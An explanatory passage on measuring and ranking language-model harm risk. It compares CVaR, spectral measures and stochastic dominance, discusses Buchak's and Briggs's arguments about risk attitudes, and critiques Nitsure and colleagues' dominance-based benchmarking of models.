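Suppose 90 percent of each service's outputs are harmless and the other 10 percent come from Model A in one service and Model B in the other. The harm rates fall to 0.8 percent for A and 0.01 percent for B. CVaR at 0.99 falls from 1 to 0.8 for A and from 5 to 0.5 for B, so B now ranks as safer.

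Yaari replaced the independence axiom with one about mixing payments instead of probabilities. For harm, the matching operation is to average two models' scores rank by rank. Averaging a model with a harmless one in this way, with 90 percent of the weight on the harmless one, divides each of the first model's scores by ten. The next table compares the two operations.

| Summary | Original models | Nine in ten outputs made harmless | Every score divided by ten |
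|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | A 0.08, B 0.05: B safer | A 0.008, B 0.005: B safer | A 0.008, B 0.005: B safer |
| CVaR at 0.99 | A 1, B 5: A safer | A 0.8, B 0.5: B safer | A 0.1, B 0.5: A safer |
| Mean of e^(0.1x) − 1 | A 0.0084, B 0.147: A safer | A 0.00084, B 0.0147: A safer | A 0.00080, B 0.00065: B safer |

The mean of scores on a curved scale always satisfies independence but can violate Yaari's axiom, and the reverse is true of a spectral measure. Only the mean of the plain scores always satisfies both.

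Whether the reversal under dilution is a mistake depends on the second premise. That premise is persuasive when the harmless outputs go to other people, since a patient who gets dangerous advice is no better off because a stranger got harmless advice. Buchak rejects it for a single person choosing a gamble, who may reasonably consider the gamble as a whole, including how bad the worst outcome is and how likely they are to avoid it.

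Buchak starts with a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. Most also prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. The two choices differ only in the payoff in a shared 89 percent of cases, which is nothing in the first choice and $1 million in the second, so the preferences violate independence. Buchak argues that they are rational. In her view, people have to decide what they want, how likely each act is to bring it about, and how much to risk a worse result for the chance of a better one, and the last of these has no single correct answer.

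This defence is weaker for a service with many users, because Bob gets only one outcome, while all of the service's outputs occur and go to different people. Weighting the worst outputs more heavily is then partly a view about fairness between people, so it needs a different argument from the one used for Bob.

### Refusing a free improvement

Briggs also argues that breaking independence leads to bad sequences of choices, and the two models can show how. Suppose 90 percent of a company's traffic is harmless whichever model it uses, and the other 10 percent is sensitive prompts on which the models behave like A and B. Someone offers the company a free classifier that identifies the sensitive prompts and lowers the harm of every harmful output by 1 percent. The company always picks the model with the lower CVaR at 0.99 on the prompts it is deciding about.

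Over all the traffic, the company prefers Model B, which scores 0.5 against Model A's 0.8. Once the classifier has picked out the sensitive prompts, the company prefers Model A on those prompts, where it scores 0.99 against Model B's 4.95. The company's eventual choice depends on how it plans ahead.

| Kind of chooser | What the company does | CVaR at 0.99 over all traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Naive: follows its current preference at each step | Accepts the classifier, then switches to Model A | 0.792 |
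| Sophisticated: predicts its later choice and works backwards | Refuses the classifier and uses Model B | 0.5 |
| Resolute: makes a plan and keeps to it | Accepts the classifier and uses Model B | 0.495 |

The sophisticated company turns down a free improvement, although the classifier with Model B would never do more harm than Model B alone and would sometimes do less. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak restates Briggs's argument as two premises, that the theory sometimes permits a plan that is worse than another available plan however things turn out, and that choosing such a plan is irrational. Buchak accepts the second premise but denies that the better plan is available to a sophisticated chooser, who can never select the whole plan at once. The chooser's later self is like another person, and two people can each act reasonably and still end up with a result that both like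 less than another. A resolute chooser never has this problem. Buchak concedes that anyone who accepts sophisticated choice and also thinks it irrational to end up with the worse plan has to give up the theory.

A company can be resolute more easily than a person can, by writing the routing rule into its software. But the rule then sends every sensitive prompt to the model with five times the CVaR on those prompts, only because the company also answers many harmless ones. Resolute choice makes the company consistent without making the rule easier to defend.

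The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objects that the mean is a better estimate of what a gamble will pay. Buchak's example has two bets on a fair coin, one on heads and one on tails, each paying 100 or nothing. Someone who maximizes expected utility values each at 50, while someone with r(p) = p² values each at 25. Whichever way the coin lands, the squared errors add up to 5,000 for the first person and 6,250 for the second. Buchak replies that the value of a gamble is for ranking choices, not predicting what the gamble will pay. Likewise, a CVaR of 5 in a safety report doesn't mean that anyone should expect harm of 5.

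Pettigrew also proposes preserving expected utility by letting the value of an outcome depend on the gamble it belongs to. Applied to CVaR at 0.95, an insult of harm 1 would count as 12.5 in Model A, where 8 percent of outputs are insults, and as 20 in a model where 4 percent are. The mean of the new scores would then equal CVaR, but a judge couldn't score an answer without knowing the model's other answers. Buchak objects that the new values don't correspond to any recognizable preference, because moving the zero point of the original scale can change the order of the new values.

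*Betweenness* is a weaker axiom than independence. It requires that anyone indifferent between two options is also indifferent between either option and a random choice of the two. *Rational risk‐aversion* (2024) argues that this requirement is compelling and that Buchak's theory violates it. CVaR violates it too, because Models A and B tie at level 0.95 but a service that picks between them at random for each prompt has a higher CVaR. Under the mean, VaR and every other measure that a single penalty can elicit, randomly mixing two equally risky models leaves the risk unchanged. The paper also objects that neither expected utility nor Buchak's theory lets a person's attitude to risk change with the stakes. The same is true of CVaR at a fixed level, which treats a tail of insults and a tail of deaths the same way apart from their scores.

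### Fixing the context

A developer can keep a tail measure and avoid the dilution problem by fixing the set of cases it applies to. In the diluted service, the worst 1 percent of all outputs is the worst 10 percent of the outputs from Model A or Model B, so the diluted figures of 0.8 and 0.5 are the two models' CVaRs at level 0.9. If the developer decides in advance that level 0.99 applies to sensitive prompts, harmless traffic can't change the share of sensitive outputs that the measure covers.

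The company can compute CVaR separately in each context and average the results, weighted by each context's share of traffic. Here that gives 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for Model A and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for Model B, so the models rank in the same order as on the sensitive prompts alone. Adding harmless contexts multiplies both figures by the same number, so independence holds between contexts and tail aversion applies only within each one.

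Liu and colleagues' fine-tuning method uses the smallest practical context, a single prompt. It takes CVaR over the answers to each prompt and then averages over prompts. The result depends heavily on how the harm is spread across prompts. If every prompt triggers Model B's harm once in a thousand answers, each prompt has a CVaR of 5 at level 0.99, and so does the average. If 0.1 percent of prompts trigger it every time, those prompts have a CVaR of 50 and the rest have 0, so the average is 0.05, which is just the mean. Taking the tail over prompt averages, as described earlier, gives the reverse. Averaging the CVaRs of single prompts is therefore a poor way to catch a few prompts that always fail.

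Wider contexts include more of that concentration but also bring back some of the dilution. No rule sets the right size, but a context in which the same people bear the risk, such as the medical questions sent to one service, fits the reason for the second premise.

### Rankings that hold for every attitude

A developer doesn't need to choose an attitude to risk when one model is safer under all the plausible ones. *Stochastic dominance* identifies these cases. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) uses two versions of it. Rewritten for harm, they are as follows.

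| | First-order dominance | Second-order dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Model X dominates Model Y if | X's VaR is no higher at any level | X's CVaR is no higher at any level |
| Equivalent condition | X's share of outputs above any threshold is no larger | X's average excess over any threshold is no larger |
| Harm scales whose means agree | Every increasing scale | Every increasing scale that curves upwards or is straight |
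| Risk measures that agree | Every monotone, law-invariant measure | Every law-invariant coherent measure, apart from technical exceptions |

Neither Model A nor Model B dominates the other. Model A has the higher VaR between levels 0.92 and 0.999 and the lower VaR above that, and their CVaRs cross at 0.95, so different measures rank them differently. If Model A did harm 1 on only 4 percent of outputs, its CVaR would be lower than Model B's at every level, so it would dominate Model B in the second order. Every spectral measure would then rank it at least as safe as Model B, and so would the mean harm on every upward-curving scale. It still wouldn't dominate in the first order, because more of its outputs would do some harm. For example, its VaR at 0.97 would be 1, while Model B's would be 0.

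Diluting both models' outputs with harmless ones also preserves dominance. Making nine in ten of each model's outputs harmless divides every exceedance rate and every average excess by ten, so a model that dominated before still does. The ranking can flip only when neither model dominates, and a developer then has to choose an attitude to risk.

Some familiar measures, such as the mean plus the standard deviation, can disagree with second-order dominance, as Nitsure and colleagues note. The mean plus the semi-deviation always agrees with it, and their list of measures that do so also includes the mean combined with the Gini tail. When written for harm, this last combination is the spectral measure with weight 2u. It equals the expected harm of the worse of two outputs, and it corresponds to Buchak's r(p) = p² on an uncurved scale.

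### Ranking language models by dominance

Researchers in language processing had already compared models with a relaxed form of first-order dominance. Nitsure and colleagues extended the idea to second-order dominance and to many metrics, which they first combine into a *metrics portfolio*.

1. Score every output of every model on each metric, with higher scores being better.
2. Replace each score with its percentile among the scores of all the models on that metric.
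3. Combine an output's percentiles with a weighted geometric mean. With two equally weighted metrics, percentiles of 0.9 and 0.4 give √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

Percentiles put metrics with different units on a common scale, but they keep only the order of the scores. In a comparison of only Models A and B, a harmless output would be at 1, an output with harm 1 at 0.0405 and an output with harm 50 at 0.0005. Almost all of the difference between harm 1 and harm 50 would be lost before any test of dominance.

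Strict dominance is rare in real data, so Nitsure and colleagues measure how far each pair of models falls short of it. They square the gap between the two models' curves at every level and add up the squares. The *violation ratio* is the share of this total that comes from levels where the supposedly better model is worse. It's 0 if that model dominates and 1 if the other does. A model's overall score is its average violation ratio against all the others. They resample the data 1,000 times to check which differences could be due to chance.

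The relaxed version loses the guarantees of true dominance. Applying it directly to the harm scores of Models A and B gives Model B a first-order ratio of 0.97, which ranks Model A as safer, but a second-order ratio of only 0.05, which ranks Model B as safer. The first-order test squares the gap of 49 between the models in the worst 0.1 percent of outputs. The second-order test compares total harm in the worst 1 percent, 2 percent and so on up to 100 percent, and weights each share equally. Model B does less harm over every share above 5 percent. A test that uses second-order dominance in this form can therefore favor the model with the rare, severe harm.

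In the main experiment, the researchers ranked 12 models on 5,000 instructions from the Mix-Instruct dataset, using eight automatic metrics that compare each answer with a reference answer. They compared the results with *mean win rate*, a common leaderboard summary. One version is the share of rival models with a lower average score. Another is the share of prompts on which a model scores at least as high as every rival, which leaves out how badly the model does on the prompts it loses. The table shows four of the models, with 1 as the best rank.

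| Model | Mean win rate | First-order | Second-order | Second-order, on ChatGPT's grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ChatGLM | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| StableLM | 8 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Flan-T5 | 6 | 11 | 12 | 11 |

Flan-T5 is sixth by mean win rate but close to last by second-order dominance. Nitsure and colleagues conclude that mean win rate is a risky basis for ranking models because it ignores how they fail. ChatGPT's grades support Flan-T5's drop independently of the automatic metrics, but they went through the same kind of dominance test, so part of the agreement may come from the method. First-order dominance also puts Flan-T5 eleventh, so the result depends little on using the second-order test. The scores measure how well the models follow instructions, not how much harm they do.

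In a second experiment, which did concern harm, five models each wrote ten completions to each of about 20,000 prompts, half of which were toxic. An automatic classifier scored the text on six measures, such as insults and threats. First-order and second-order rankings were the same on the combined set. On the completions alone, the larger Llama 2 models ranked as more toxic, which Nitsure and colleagues say agrees with another benchmark.

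The combined rankings need checking. When the classifier scored each completion together with its prompt, Falcon 40B ranked last on both the toxic and the non-toxic prompts but second on the two sets combined. Llama 2 70B ranked first on the toxic prompts and last on the combined set. If every other model had truly dominated Falcon 40B on both sets, Falcon 40B would have ranked last overall. The percentiles and violation ratios in the paper's method don't always follow this rule, but the changes in rank are large enough that an error in the table is also possible.

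The theorems behind the significance tests also fit harm scores poorly. They assume that scores vary smoothly, with no value shared by many outputs, but most harm scores are exactly 0.

### Dominance after 2024

*Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) removed the need to combine the metrics first. Its test compares models on several metrics together and accounts for how the metrics vary with one another. Unlike tests on each metric alone, it could distinguish a model whose toxic answers are also its inaccurate ones from a model that gives toxic and inaccurate answers at the same rates but on different occasions. Like the earlier method, it relaxes dominance to "almost" dominance, so its ranking is statistical and isn't guaranteed to hold for every attitude to risk.

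In 2026, Chittepu and colleagues used the method described earlier to make first-order dominance over the starting model a training target, but a model can meet that target without dominating the starting model.

The method doesn't guarantee dominance over a model trained by Safe RLHF either. Second-order dominance requires average harm to be no higher, and the model trained with CVaR weights did more harm on average, so it doesn't dominate in either order. The models trained with equal or exponential weights did slightly less harm on average than the Safe RLHF model, but the differences were smaller than the variation between training runs.
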